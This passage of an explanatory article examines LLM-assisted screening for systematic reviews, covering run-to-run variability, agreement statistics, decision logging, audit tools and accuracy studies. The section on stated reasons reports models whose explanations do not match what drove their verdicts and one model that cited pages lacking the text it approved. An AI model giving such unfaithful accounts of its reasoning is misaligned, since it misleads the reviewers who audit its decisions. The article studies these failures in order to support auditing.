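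Editing the prompt can have a similar effect. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses*, which tested Llama and Mistral models, found that adding the review's eligibility criteria to the prompt raised the F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity) by about 8 percentage points. Adding the review's title raised it by about 5, and prompt length made no measurable difference. A careful team would record changes like these, but smaller ones are easier to forget. Dennstädt and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Huotala and colleagues, found that results changed significantly when they asked for ratings from 1 to 10 instead of 1 to 5.

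Huotala and colleagues also tried slightly reworded instructions that asked the model only about each criterion, and used ordinary code to derive the overall verdict from its answers. GPT-5.5's sensitivity fell from 41% to 35%.

### The order in which people label records

An active-learning tool has no prompt, but its ranking depends on the decisions people have given it so far. Suppose two teams use the same software to screen the same records for the falls review, and would agree on every record. If Team A starts with a trial of balance classes and Team B starts with a trial of strength training in nursing homes, the tool then shows Team A more records about balance classes and Team B more records about nursing homes.

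If both teams read all the records, they end up with the same decisions and, with a simple model such as ASReview's default, practically the same weights. If they stop early, their decisions and weights may differ. For example, if the exercise trial comes up 1,850th in Team A's queue and 2,000th in Team B's, and both teams stop at 1,900, Team A reads the abstract and keeps the trial while Team B never sees it, even though neither team misjudged a record.

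In the simulations by de Bruin and colleagues, the starting records mattered more than the choice between ASReview's default and "heavy" models. A team can make its queue repeatable by saving the starting records, the seed, the software version and every decision in order. Someone else should then be able to replay the screening and recover even the rankings that the program did not store, but the replay will not show what would have happened with different starting records.

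### Counting the records that change sides

Suppose a tool screens the same 10,000 records twice. Each run keeps 1,000 records, and 800 of them are the same.

| | Second run keeps | Second run rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run keeps | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| First run rejects | 200 | 8,800 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The runs agree on 9,600 records, a raw agreement of 96%. Most of this is easy to achieve, since two runs that each kept 1,000 records at random would agree on about 82%: both would keep a record 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would reject it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, p_o, and the agreement expected by chance, p_e, and calculates how much of the possible improvement on chance the runs achieved:

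κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.96 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.78

The two runs disagreed on 400 records, a third of the 1,200 that at least one run kept, even though their agreement of 0.78 counts as "substantial" on the scale that Shin and colleagues use. Whether those records went any further would depend on which run the team used.

Kappa tends to fall when one answer is rare, even if the runs disagree on few records. For this reason Huotala and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of records kept. Here that is 0.18, which gives an AC1 of 0.95, compared with a kappa of 0.78 for the same table. AC1 is less erratic, but it depends mostly on agreement about obvious rejections. Because the rare answer is the one that matters in screening, AC1 can make a tool look steadier than it is. Reporting the table itself, or at least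 the number of records whose decision changed, avoids the problem.

Two runs can have the same sensitivity but miss different studies. If 100 records are eligible and each run keeps 95 of them, both have a sensitivity of 95%, but they may have missed the same five studies or two entirely different sets of five.

### Two experiments with repeated runs

Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) measured this directly in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*. A scoping review maps the research on a broad question, and theirs asked what people infer from other people's gaze. Eligibility is harder to judge here than in a review of drug trials, since a paper may mention eye tracking without addressing what a look means. After the review lead removed clearly irrelevant titles, 1,131 records remained. The lead screened all of them, four trained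 psychology students divided them up, and ChatGPT and Gemini screened them in seven runs through the ordinary web interfaces. A record went on to full-text review if any of four screenings chosen beforehand had kept it. The lead then read 859 papers and judged 316 eligible.

Two of the seven runs, on 17 and 18 March 2026, gave GPT-5.4 the same prompt and the same records in the same order, split into 12 files with a new conversation for each. The totals were similar. The first run kept 493 records, including 261 of the eligible studies, and the second kept 509, including 262 of the eligible studies. Kappa between the runs was 0.83. But the decisions differed on 94 records, 29 of which were eligible studies. The first run alone kept 14 of these, and the second alone kept the other 15, so a review that relied on either run would have missed eligible studies that the other kept.

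The lead and the students agreed on 73% of the records, while the two GPT-5.4 runs agreed on 92%, and 98 eligible studies were kept by only one of the two human screenings. But the people had far fewer misses in common. If the two runs had missed studies independently, they would have shared about 9 misses (55 × 54 / 316), but they shared 40. The lead and the students would have shared about 10 by chance, and they shared 6. That 6 is probably too low, because a study that both had missed was counted only if an LLM had kept it. The difference is still large, and the overlap between the runs' misses limits what a second run can recover.

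Splitting the records into files differently, a seemingly technical change, had a larger effect than repeating the run. When Figalová and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 all 1,131 records in one file instead of 12, its sensitivity fell from 83% to 67%. They ran each arrangement too few times to be sure that the file size was the cause, but readers couldn't tell which arrangement was used from a methods section that gave only the model and the prompt.

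In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open-weight model with 1.2 billion parameters on abstracts that people had already judged for a review of generative AI in computer science teaching. They used 315 abstracts for training and 56 for a first test, then ran the model three times on the remaining 8,277 records, at temperatures of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. It made the same decision on every record in all three runs, a kappa of 1.0.

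That result may be weak evidence about the model. The methods section describes greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the likeliest token. Temperature then has no effect, so the three runs would have repeated the same calculation. The model was also wrong about some records in every run, missing 3 of the 34 eligible ones and keeping about 1,120 ineligible ones. Summary measures of its agreement with the human decisions differed widely, at 86% in raw terms, 0.84 by AC1 and 0.045 by kappa.

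The table compares these runs with those of Shin and colleagues and with the invented example. Kappa for the orthopaedic records was calculated from the published counts.

| Model and interval | Records | Changed sides | Share | Kappa between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 10,000 | 400 | 4.0% | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4, one day | 1,131 | 94 | 8.3% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 Pro, three weeks | 165 | 9 | 5.5% | 0.70 |
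| Gemini 2.5 Pro, three weeks | 165 | 11 | 6.7% | 0.65 |
| GPT-5, three weeks | 165 | 41 | 24.8% | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned 1.2-billion-parameter model | 8,277 | 0 | 0% | 1.00 |

GPT-5 Pro changed a smaller share of its decisions than GPT-5.4 but had a lower kappa, because it kept only about a tenth of its records while GPT-5.4 kept almost half. The newer models Huotala and colleagues tested might be steadier, but their experiment compared different models and did not repeat runs of the same model.

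### What each remedy costs

The easiest remedy is to request a dated snapshot by its full name and report that name. This protects against a vendor reusing an old name for a new model without notice. It does not prevent small numerical differences, and it works only until the vendor retires the snapshot, which is a problem for reviews that teams update for years. The team then has to test the replacement on records it has already judged and count the eligible studies the new model misses, since a much stricter model may have a similar overall score.

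Storing an open-weight model locally removes the risk that a provider will retire it. A small model can run on modest hardware. Yamoah and colleagues trained theirs in about two minutes with less than 40 gigabytes of graphics memory, though they needed several hundred labelled abstracts. With the same software, hardware, seed and batches, the answers should repeat exactly. Software that gives the same answer whatever the batch size is slower. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with standard software and 42 to 55 seconds with the lab's version. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes an alternative, LLM-42, which checks the output and redoes parts of it only for requests that need exact repetition.

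A local model can also repeat a bad decision on every run. In tests by Hida and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B had the same accuracy in all five runs on each of the two reviews, matching the accuracy of rejecting every paper.

Running a hosted model several times and taking a majority vote works well for records on which the model rarely makes mistakes. If the chance of "exclude" is 10% in each run, and the runs are independent, a majority vote of three runs lowers it to 2.8%. For the exercise trial, where the chance is 45%, three runs lower it only to 43% and five to 41%. *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* tested a different review task, judging how far flaws in a study may have distorted its results. GPT-5-mini gave the same rating in all five runs for 62% of 1,019 assessments, and a majority vote barely changed its performance.

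Keeping a record if either of two runs keeps it improves sensitivity more. In the gaze review, it would have raised the number of eligible studies GPT-5.4 found from 261 to 276, but added 55 papers to read in full. The lead and the students together found 310, with 647 papers to read instead of 548.

Hida and colleagues suggest automating only the decisions on which all runs agree and sending the rest to people. For the two GPT-5.4 runs, this would have meant reading 94 abstracts, less than two hours' work at the review lead's pace. The 40 eligible studies that both runs rejected would still have been missed, so they also propose checking a sample of the unanimous decisions. Using models from different companies might help, but Huotala and colleagues warn that such models share much of their training data and so probably some of their mistakes.

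Screening the same records several times costs more, though the total is usually small compared with the cost of labour. At the prices Huotala and colleagues paid, one pass over 10,000 records would cost roughly $380 with Claude Opus 4.7 and $80 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Five passes would cost roughly $1,900 and $400.

Archiving is the only one of these remedies that still works once the model is no longer available. If the team saves the text it sent, the prompt, the settings, the model's name, the date and the unedited output, every decision stays traceable, even if nobody can reproduce it. Figalová and colleagues published their prompts, input data and screening outputs, so anyone can look up the 94 records whose decisions changed. Storage costs almost nothing, but the team has to set up the archive before screening starts, because many tools keep only the final answer.

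The recorded answer can depend on which output the team saves. In another of the gaze review's runs, GPT-5.4 judged the records ten at a time in the chat window and then generated a spreadsheet of its decisions. Figalová and colleagues did not compare every row with the chat. If GPT-5.4 miscopied a decision, the spreadsheet would differ from its original judgment of the abstract, and the team could find the error only by checking the saved conversation.

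## What a decision record can show, and whether a model's stated reasons can be trusted

A decision record is the stored entry that lets someone trace a single screening decision, and it includes the model's original answers. The table shows an invented record for the exercise trial, which an LLM rejected because of the participants' mean age and a reviewer then restored.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
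| Record identifier | 4817, plus the PubMed number |
| Text sent | Title and abstract, copied exactly as the software sent them |
| Criteria version | Protocol 1.2: randomised trial, exercise, falls counted, participants 65 or over |
| Prompt | Full wording of prompt 4, which asks for yes, no or unclear on each criterion |
| Model and version | Full name of the dated snapshot |
| Date | 14 September 2026, 10:32 |
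| Settings | Temperature 0, seed 7 |
| Raw output | "Randomised: yes. Exercise: yes. Falls: yes. Aged 65 or over: no, the mean age is 63. Probability of inclusion: 0.30." |
| Quoted passage | "mean age 63", characters 212 to 222 |
| Score | 0.30 |
| Parsed decision | Exclude, under the rule that one "no" rejects a record |
| Human change | Reviewer B, 16 September: include, because the full text may report people over 65 separately |

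Some of these fields matter only when something has gone wrong. If the software cut off the end of the abstract, the stored text will be shorter than the abstract in the database. If the parser misread the answer, the raw output and the parsed decision will differ. The last row is stored alongside the LLM's verdict. If the tool overwrote the verdict instead, the record would look like an ordinary inclusion, and the team could not count how often its reviewers overruled the model.

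The criteria, prompt, model and settings are the same for thousands of records, so a team can store them once per run. Plans for documenting AI screening tend to focus on these shared fields. *Exploring Bias in Medical Applications of Large Language Models*, a review protocol, includes plans to document the models, versions, access dates, prompting strategy, input fields, labels, thresholds and rules for uncertain outputs. From these, an outsider could see how the team screened, but would also need the fields that differ from record to record to find out what happened to a particular one.

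### A browser tool that stores probabilities and passages

The TiAb Review Plugin, a browser extension released in April 2026, keeps both sets of fields in a Google Sheets spreadsheet. According to *TiAb Review Plugin*, the user first pastes in the review protocol. An LLM then turns the criteria into a screening prompt, which the user can edit before the run. At this stage, "65 or over" could become "older adults". The tool saves both a snapshot of the criteria and the prompt, so an auditor can compare them.

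The extension sends each title and abstract to the model and prompts it for a probability of inclusion between 0 and 1, a list of reasons, and the supporting passages with their exact character positions. The prompt also has an instruction to include a record when in doubt. The extension writes each full response into its own row, along with the record and run identifiers, the time and the extension's version. Another sheet has one row per run, with the model, settings, prompt, criteria, threshold and counts.

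A person sets the threshold only after this, using a slider that previews how many records each value would keep or reject. The exercise trial, with a probability of 0.30, is excluded if the person chooses 0.5 and included if the person chooses 0.25. The stored reason, that the mean age is below 65, is the same in both cases. An auditor who read only that reason would not learn that the trial was excluded partly because someone set the threshold above 0.30.

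The log records human decisions in separate rows, so an override leaves the LLM's answer in place. But anyone with editing rights to the spreadsheet can change a cell, and finding the original entry then depends on Google's revision history. The abstracts are in a different sheet from the decisions, so if a colleague corrected an abstract after the run, the decision would point to text that the model never received. A hosted model may return a different answer to the same request, so the log can provide only traceability, not the full reproducibility that the tool's makers claim.

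The makers tuned the LLM mode on 1,993 records about animal models of depression, where the best of 16 configurations found 96.1% of the relevant records. They then ran that configuration, with Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and a fixed threshold of 0.5, on 16,645 records from five sepsis reviews. It missed 4 of the 259 relevant records and rejected between 49% and 88% of each set, for about $23 in total. These are good results on reviews with clearly defined criteria, but the makers tested only the verdicts, not whether the stored reasons were right or whether the highlighted passages supported them.

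In a later comparison on the depression records, the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash found 88.9% of the relevant records at a threshold of 0.5, and 72.2% of what it kept was relevant. At 0.05 it found 97.5%, and 38.9% of what it kept was relevant. The lower threshold finds about 24 more relevant records but roughly doubles the number people have to read, from about 345 to 700. A stored score of 0.30 therefore means little unless the model's name and the threshold are recorded with it.

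In September 2026 the makers added a full-text stage. The LLM receives the PDF and returns a verdict, a probability, a reason, an exclusion category from the team's own list, and two to five verbatim quotes with page numbers. Because people and the LLM choose from the same list, the tool can flag articles that everyone excluded but for different reasons. Nobody has measured how accurate this stage is, or how often the quotes appear on the cited pages.

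### A pipeline that scores passages before an LLM judges them

Mortezaagha and Rahgozar (2025), in *An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews*, tried to make every step from the article's text to the verdict open to inspection. Their software cuts an article into overlapping chunks of three to five sentences. It converts each chunk, and the inclusion and exclusion wording of each criterion, into an embedding. The score of a chunk for one criterion is

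s = cos(chunk, inclusion wording) − cos(chunk, exclusion wording)

where cos, the cosine similarity, is higher the closer two texts are in meaning. Suppose the falls review used this software, and the paragraph on the exercise trial's participants scored 0.52 against "people aged 65 or over" and 0.46 against "people under 65". Then s = 0.06 for the population criterion. If the chunk's next best criterion scored 0.04, the margin between the two would be 0.02. A small margin means that the chunk fits several criteria about equally well.

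The software then applies nine rules to the score and the margin.

| | Small margin | Medium margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Medium score | Maybe | Maybe | Accept |
| Low score | Reject | Reject | Maybe |

The rules are "fuzzy" because a score can fall partly into more than one row. A value of 0.06 might count as mostly medium and partly high. Several rules then apply in part, and the software combines their results into one number between 0 and 1, called μ. Chunks with a μ of at least 0.4 that are also in the top 15% for their article go to an LLM, GPT-4.1-mini in the test. The LLM receives the chunk and the criterion and returns yes, no or maybe, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a short explanation. A "no" lowers the chunk's μ or flags the chunk as uncertain, but does not reject the article.

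Finally, the software combines the chunks for each criterion:

p = 1 − (1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₂)(1 − μ₃)…

Two chunks with μ of 0.5 and 0.4 give p = 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70. An article passes if p reaches the threshold for all four criteria (population, intervention, outcome and study approach). With this formula, many chunks of weak evidence can produce a high p. Five chunks at 0.4 give 0.92, and the articles in the test had about 200 chunks each. The software can limit the calculation to the highest-scoring few chunks, so an auditor needs to know that limit as well as the scores.

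The software logs the chunks' positions in the text, the scores, the rules that applied, μ, and the LLM's labels and explanations. Anyone can recompute μ by hand from the scores and rules, but the origins of the scores and the LLM's labels are harder to follow. The 0.06 that enters the rule table comes from embeddings, which a reader cannot interpret. It reflects similarity of wording and topic, which is a poor way to establish whether 63 is less than 65. The LLM's "no" comes with an explanation but no calculation that a reader could repeat.

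Mortezaagha and Rahgozar tested the pipeline on only 16 articles, all of which experts had judged eligible. It recognised the population in 13, the intervention in 14, the outcome in 14 and the study approach in 12. Only 8 articles met all four criteria, so a team that relied on the pipeline would have lost half of its eligible studies. Two simpler versions did worse and found all four in only 4 and 2 articles. The test included no ineligible articles, so it cannot show how well the pipeline rejects them.

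The chunk-level explanations looked much better than the pipeline's verdicts, which failed half of the eligible articles. Mortezaagha and Rahgozar gave GPT-5 the chunks and GPT-4.1-mini's judgments on them, and GPT-5 agreed with 625 of 636. They checked the same material themselves and agreed with 611. They treat the agreement between the models as a sign of stability rather than proof that the judgments are correct, since two models can share a bias. Both GPT-5 and the human checkers could also see the explanations when deciding whether to agree. Three expert reviewers rated 99% of the explanations for included chunks as clear.

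### Plausible reasons and actual causes

A model's stated reason can fit a record without having produced the decision. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what produced the output, and plausible if it convinces a reader. An LLM generates its explanation in the same way as any other text, so a plausible explanation is not guaranteed to be faithful. If the model gives its verdict first, it then generates a reason to go with that verdict. Asking for the reason first helps only if the verdict depends on it.

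Screening studies have mostly measured whether a model's stated reasons are plausible. *LitAutoScreener* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared three LLMs with human reviewers on 1,133 records about the safety of vaccines against RSV, a respiratory virus. The models' exclusion reasons matched the human reasons in 94.8% to 98.9% of cases. This agreement is useful and would be hard to achieve with random reasons. But a model could match the human reason simply because most rejected records have one obvious defect, which any competent reader would name regardless of why the model rejected the record.

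Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence in *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* that a model's decision can contradict its stated reason. They examined disagreements between LLMs and people on just over 1,000 papers from six software engineering reviews. In a review of time pressure, one model often gave a correct rationale and then the wrong decision. They suspect the cause was a negatively worded criterion, which excluded a paper if "the task studied is not a software development task". A paper about programming should pass because that statement is false, but the model could describe such a paper correctly and still exclude it. Another model handled the same criterion without trouble.

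Mäntylä and colleagues also found that a model's overall verdict sometimes contradicted its own answers on the individual criteria. In the time pressure review, a paper needed to meet only one of the inclusion criteria, but the LLMs sometimes rejected papers for not meeting them all. When the team had the models judge each criterion separately and combined the answers in ordinary code, they found four papers wrongly excluded through this error. The models were small ones from 2025, and the team did not report how often reasons and verdicts disagreed.

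Models may also agree more on the verdict than on the criteria behind it. When Huotala and colleagues compared their models pair by pair, agreement (Gwet's AC1) averaged 0.86 on the overall decision but 0.78 on individual inclusion criteria. In one review, agreement ranged from 0.71 to 0.97 across criteria. Two models can therefore both reject the exercise trial, one because of age and the other because of uncertainty about whether falls were a main outcome.

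The closest thing to a proper test of faithfulness in screening comes from matching patients to clinical trials, a similar task in which the model also compares a text with eligibility criteria. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) took patients whom an LLM had rejected and edited their records so that the stated reasons for rejection no longer held. A second LLM discarded edits that failed to remove those reasons or that introduced contradictions. The original LLM then judged the edited records. If its stated reasons had been the real and complete ones, it should have accepted every patient.

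The test edited patient records to remove every reason a model had given for a rejection, then checked whether the model changed its decision. The best of six set-ups did so in 65.0% of cases and the worst in 26.6%. A set-up with GPT-5 reached 59.5%. Asking one matcher to list everything that would have to change raised its rate only from 48.9% to 57.7%. Bad edits explain some of the failures, because a clinician who checked a sample judged only about 80% of the edits valid. If every changed decision came from a valid edit, the best set-up's rate on valid edits would be about 81%. Even then, it would have kept nearly one in five rejections after all its stated reasons were removed. The patient records were synthetic and newer models exist, but the same error could occur in abstract screening, and nobody appears to have run this test there.

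Studies outside screening point the same way, though most tested older models. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) measured how much each fact in a medical exam question affected an LLM's answer and compared this with how often the LLM's explanations mentioned that fact. GPT-3.5 had a moderate faithfulness score of 0.50. On one example question, GPT-4o scored 0.13 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.27. One model's explanations for that question rarely mentioned the patient's mental state on arrival, although this was among the facts that most affected its answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers steered models' answers with cues that the models' explanations never mentioned.

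Newer models' written reasoning may be more closely tied to their answers. According to the research survey *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), answers are often independent of the written reasoning that precedes them, but the link is stronger on hard problems and in models trained specifically to reason. Deciding whether an abstract reports a randomised trial is not a hard problem, but the written reasoning might matter more for borderline records such as the exercise trial, which are also the ones an auditor is most likely to check.

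### Checking the quotation

A quotation is the easiest part of an explanation to check, because a program can search the stored text for it. Such checks are needed because an LLM can cite pages that don't contain the text it approves. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of data from published studies and asked an LLM to compare it with the originals. The LLM approved 40 cells that held data from the wrong row or column, and gave page numbers as their source. It also approved three of four unrelated snippets that the researchers had inserted, and for two of them it cited pages where the text did not appear.

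*Application of large language models to the annotation of cell lines*, a genomics study, describes a way to check whether a model's quotes occur in its input. A strict version ignores only capitalisation and extra spaces. A normalised version also ignores everything that is not a letter or a digit, so a different type of dash does not count as a mismatch. A quote that fails only the strict check differs from the input in formatting, and one that fails both is a paraphrase or an invention.

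Normalised matching needs care with eligibility criteria because it turns both "aged <65" and "aged >65" into "aged65", so a quote that reverses the trial's age limit would pass. It also treats 6.3 and 63 as the same number. For screening, it would be sensible to accept strict matches automatically and have a person check the rest. Where a tool stores character positions, as the TiAb Review Plugin does, the program can also compare the text at those positions with the quote. An LLM processes tokens and may miscount characters, so a quote with the wrong positions may still be genuine.

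A quote can pass the check and still be a bad reason for the decision. In the AISysRev trial, the models often kept papers that mentioned time pressure only as background and were very unlikely to contain evidence about it. Huotala and colleagues report that the models' explanations accurately pointed to those mentions.

Many exclusions also rest on missing information. If a model rejects a record because the abstract reports no randomisation, there is no passage to quote in support of the decision. A program could search the text for "random" and similar terms, which would catch an obvious oversight but miss a trial that described its method in other words.

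### Changing the fact

Once the quotation has passed, the auditor can test whether the quoted fact affected the verdict by changing that fact and running the model again. For the exercise trial, the auditor would change only "mean age 63" to "all aged 65 or over, mean age 74". Each version needs several runs because the verdict on a borderline record can change by chance. If the model excludes the original abstract in nine of ten runs and the edited one in only one of ten, age clearly affects the verdict. If it also excludes the edited abstract nine times, something else was enough to exclude it, perhaps an objection, missing from the stored reason, to "usual activities" as a comparison.

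Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used this method to investigate thousands of odd LLM behaviours. In one case, the model Gemma 3 was asked about a short function and, in 26 of 30 responses, misstated the range of numbers it could return. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses, so the names had caused most of the errors. The researchers discarded experiments that changed several things at once. This is a good rule for abstracts too, because an auditor who rewrote the age and also shortened the abstract could not tell which change had mattered.

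They also tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity could replace such experiments. None of the three tools helped another LLM predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. They concluded that anyone with access to the model could run the edited input instead, an approach that suits review teams well. At the TiAb Review Plugin's cost of about a tenth of a cent per record, running the original and edited versions ten times each would cost about two cents. The hard part is writing an edit that is realistic and changes only one thing.

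Asking a model what would have changed its decision is less reliable than editing the input and running it again. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on simple predictions, such as whether a person of a given age and education earned over $50,000. When asked for any change that would reverse the prediction, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was larger than necessary. To turn a cheap house into an expensive one, for instance, OpenAI's o3 often chose the largest possible house. When asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the share of answers that reversed the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. In the falls review, a model might reply that it would have included the trial at a mean age of 64. The team would need to run the abstract with 64 in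 it to find out whether that was true.

*A rubric landscape* warns that a changed verdict does not by itself show that the original explanation was faithful. In the example, the edit introduced the words "65 or over", which also appear in the criterion, so the model might have responded to the matching phrase without comparing any ages. Writing "aged 66 to 84" instead would separate the two possibilities. An unchanged verdict can also mislead, because a record that fails several criteria should stay excluded when only one of the facts changes. The auditor therefore has to remove all the stated reasons together.

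Building such checks into the tool helps somewhat. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that sorts bank alerts about possible money laundering and names the facts that would reverse each decision. Adding a step to validate those facts raised the share that really reversed the decision from 41% to 58%. The system's score for revising its explanation when a cited piece of evidence was removed also rose, from 0.57 to 0.76.

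### Letting code make the decision

A team can avoid part of the problem by not asking the LLM for the decision. *Accountable AI* proposes a system in which LLMs only translate the trial's criteria and the patient's record into logical statements. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all hold, then derives the decision from those statements, so the stated reason is the one that produced the decision. The solver also works out the smallest change that would reverse it. With GPT-4.1, the system was slightly more accurate than the best matcher that relied on the LLM alone (F1 score of 0.90 against 0.88).

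The errors instead arise in the translation and in the treatment of missing information. The researchers traced 59 decisions on which the system, running on GPT-5-mini, disagreed with the benchmark. Ten came from mistranslated text, and 31 from assumptions about facts missing from the patient's record. Missing facts are at least as common in abstracts, which is why screening prompts tell the model to keep doubtful records. LLMs do not follow such instructions reliably. When the researchers put explicit rules for missing information in the prompt, two GPT-5 matchers reached the required decision in only 66% and 68% of cases.

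For title and abstract screening, a few lines of code can replace the solver. Mäntylä and colleagues recommend this set-up, in which the LLM judges only the individual criteria. The decision record for the exercise trial follows this design. The "no" on age certainly caused the exclusion, because the rule rejects a study on a single "no" and the other three answers were "yes". The auditor still doesn't know why the model answered "no" on age, but can test this much smaller question by editing one fact.

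### The comparison with an unexplained human vote

Defenders of LLM screening can fairly reply that this is a higher standard than anyone applies to human reviewers, who normally reject abstracts without giving a reason. An LLM that rejects 9,000 records can produce a reason with quotations for each, and an imperfect reason seems better than none. A human reviewer's reason may also be a rationalisation, especially if given months later.

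A model's stated reasons can help an auditor find mistakes, even if they don't reflect how the model reached its verdict. In one of the reviews that Mäntylä and colleagues studied, an LLM rejected a paper on the grounds that the truck maker Volvo Trucks was not part of the software industry, although the team counted any company that develops software. The stated reason shows that the model's interpretation of the criterion differed from the team's. A reviewer who sorted the exclusions by reason could find every record with the same problem and reword the criterion. A human vote recorded without a reason would not reveal the problem. *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (2026) recommends using explanations to help inspect samples of output and refine the criteria and prompts.

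Rationales can also expose human errors. In three of the six reviews, Mäntylä and colleagues found four relevant papers that people had rejected and then reconsidered after reading an LLM's reasons for including them. One, a study of time pressure and improvisation in a software team, directly matched the review's topic, but both human reviewers had missed it.

The reply is also right when a reviewer can compare the reason with the study. The exercise trial's eligibility depends on the trial and the protocol, not on what happened inside the model. If a reviewer reads the full text and confirms that it gives no separate results for people over 65, the exclusion is justified even if the LLM reached it by accident. The stored reason saves the reviewer from having to find the relevant fact, though a persuasive reason can also sway a reviewer who should have objected.

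Reading a model's stated reasons is no substitute for reading the records. Suppose an auditor reads 50 rationales, finds them all sensible and concludes that the other 8,950 exclusions are sound. That assumes the model applies the criteria it cites, which the patient-matching experiment puts in doubt. Sensible reasons are only weak evidence that there is no problem, though absurd ones are good evidence that there is. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, a review from September 2026, had two open-weight models give structured answers for each criterion and found that this improved auditability. In the human-checked sample, the models found only 67.5% and 80% of the eligible studies. The review team did not let them exclude records on their own.

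The comparison also leaves out that human reviewers can explain their decisions. For *SciLitBench* (2026), a benchmark for LLM-assisted reviews, researchers wrote a short justification with quoted evidence for each of their full-text decisions. The justifications documented the review, and LLMs given them as examples screened full texts more accurately. Writing them takes time, so few teams would do it for 9,000 abstracts. But a team would have time to write them for the few dozen borderline records it discusses anyway, and each one would give a reason that its author can still defend when someone asks.

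## What accuracy studies show, and what they leave unverified

Reviewers often abandon automation tools. In the 2022 survey that Tahmasebi and colleagues cite, the biggest barrier was not knowing enough about how well a given tool performed. Stored reasons do little to fill that gap because each concerns a single record. Accuracy studies are supposed to fill it, and in those from 2025 and 2026, screening sensitivity ranges from 82% to 100%. The tools differ, but the studies also differ in which records they used, whose decisions they treated as correct, and how well they separated testing from tuning.

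### Results from 2025 and 2026

otto-SR, a system that uses LLMs to screen records, extract data and assess the risk of bias, has some of the best accuracy figures. Christian Cao and colleagues first posted a preprint about it in June 2025. In the revised version of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, otto-SR screened 32,357 records from five reviews with a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.9%. Graduate-level researchers reached 81.7% and 98.1%. The reference standard was the original reviews' decisions after full-text screening.

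Cao and colleagues then used otto-SR to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews with 146,276 records. This took two days, according to a *Nature* news story excerpted in Price (2025). In most of the reviews, otto-SR did not wrongly exclude any studies.

Otto-SR's developers ran the accuracy study themselves, and outsiders cannot repeat it. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, they had not publicly released the system as of 2026, and it uses models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which newer models have since replaced. Knowledgespeak reports that when Cochrane launched its own evaluation of AI tools in February 2026, it complained that many existing evaluations rely on studies by tool developers.

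*SciLitBench* tested 22 open-weight models on a review of methods for automating literature reviews. Voting among several models worked best. One voting rule found every eligible record in the test set, with a precision of 27.5%, and would have spared reviewers about 90% of the reading. Another found at least 98% of them, with a precision of 41%. Stating the inclusion criteria in the prompt raised the average F2 score, which favours sensitivity over precision, by 17% compared with a generic question. Also asking for reasons to exclude brought the gain to 29%.

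Two studies of GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model from August 2025, used recent Cochrane reviews and reached nearly opposite conclusions. In *Dual-Model LLM Ensemble via Web Chat Interfaces Reaches Near-Perfect Sensitivity*, researchers gave 736 abstracts from 16 reviews to GPT-5 Thinking and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and kept any abstract that either model included. Sensitivity was 99.7%, but specificity was 49.3%. In *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026) had GPT-5 Thinking rank 144,120 abstracts from 25 reviews by how likely they were to be included. It placed 79% of the main reports of included studies in the top 15%, but reviewers would have had to read 89% of the abstracts to find the last one.

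Sung and colleagues also tried ASReview on ten of the reviews. The first 500 records in each queue contained 89% of the included publications. They stopped there, so the remaining 46 may have turned up soon afterwards. They concluded that people still need to read every abstract unless the review can tolerate missing some studies.

Vendors report high accuracy for their own commercial tools. Elicit, an LLM-based research assistant, advertises 97% sensitivity and 93% specificity on abstracts. Nested Knowledge's *NK Capabilities and Validations* (2025) reports 94% accuracy for the platform's criteria-based screening, measured against experts, but gives no sensitivity figure.

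Another Nested Knowledge feature, Robot Screener, did less well in a test by users. Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, repeated a finished review of the costs of metastatic pancreatic cancer. People screened 52 records to train the tool, which then judged the other 1,307. Its sensitivity was between 82% and 87% throughout, and its precision was about 40%. It kept 251 records, while the original team had kept 89. The platform had no full-text screening at the time, so Wang-Silvanto and colleagues improvised it from a data extraction feature. This workaround found only 17 of the 61 studies in the original review, but it was not a fair test of a purpose-built tool.

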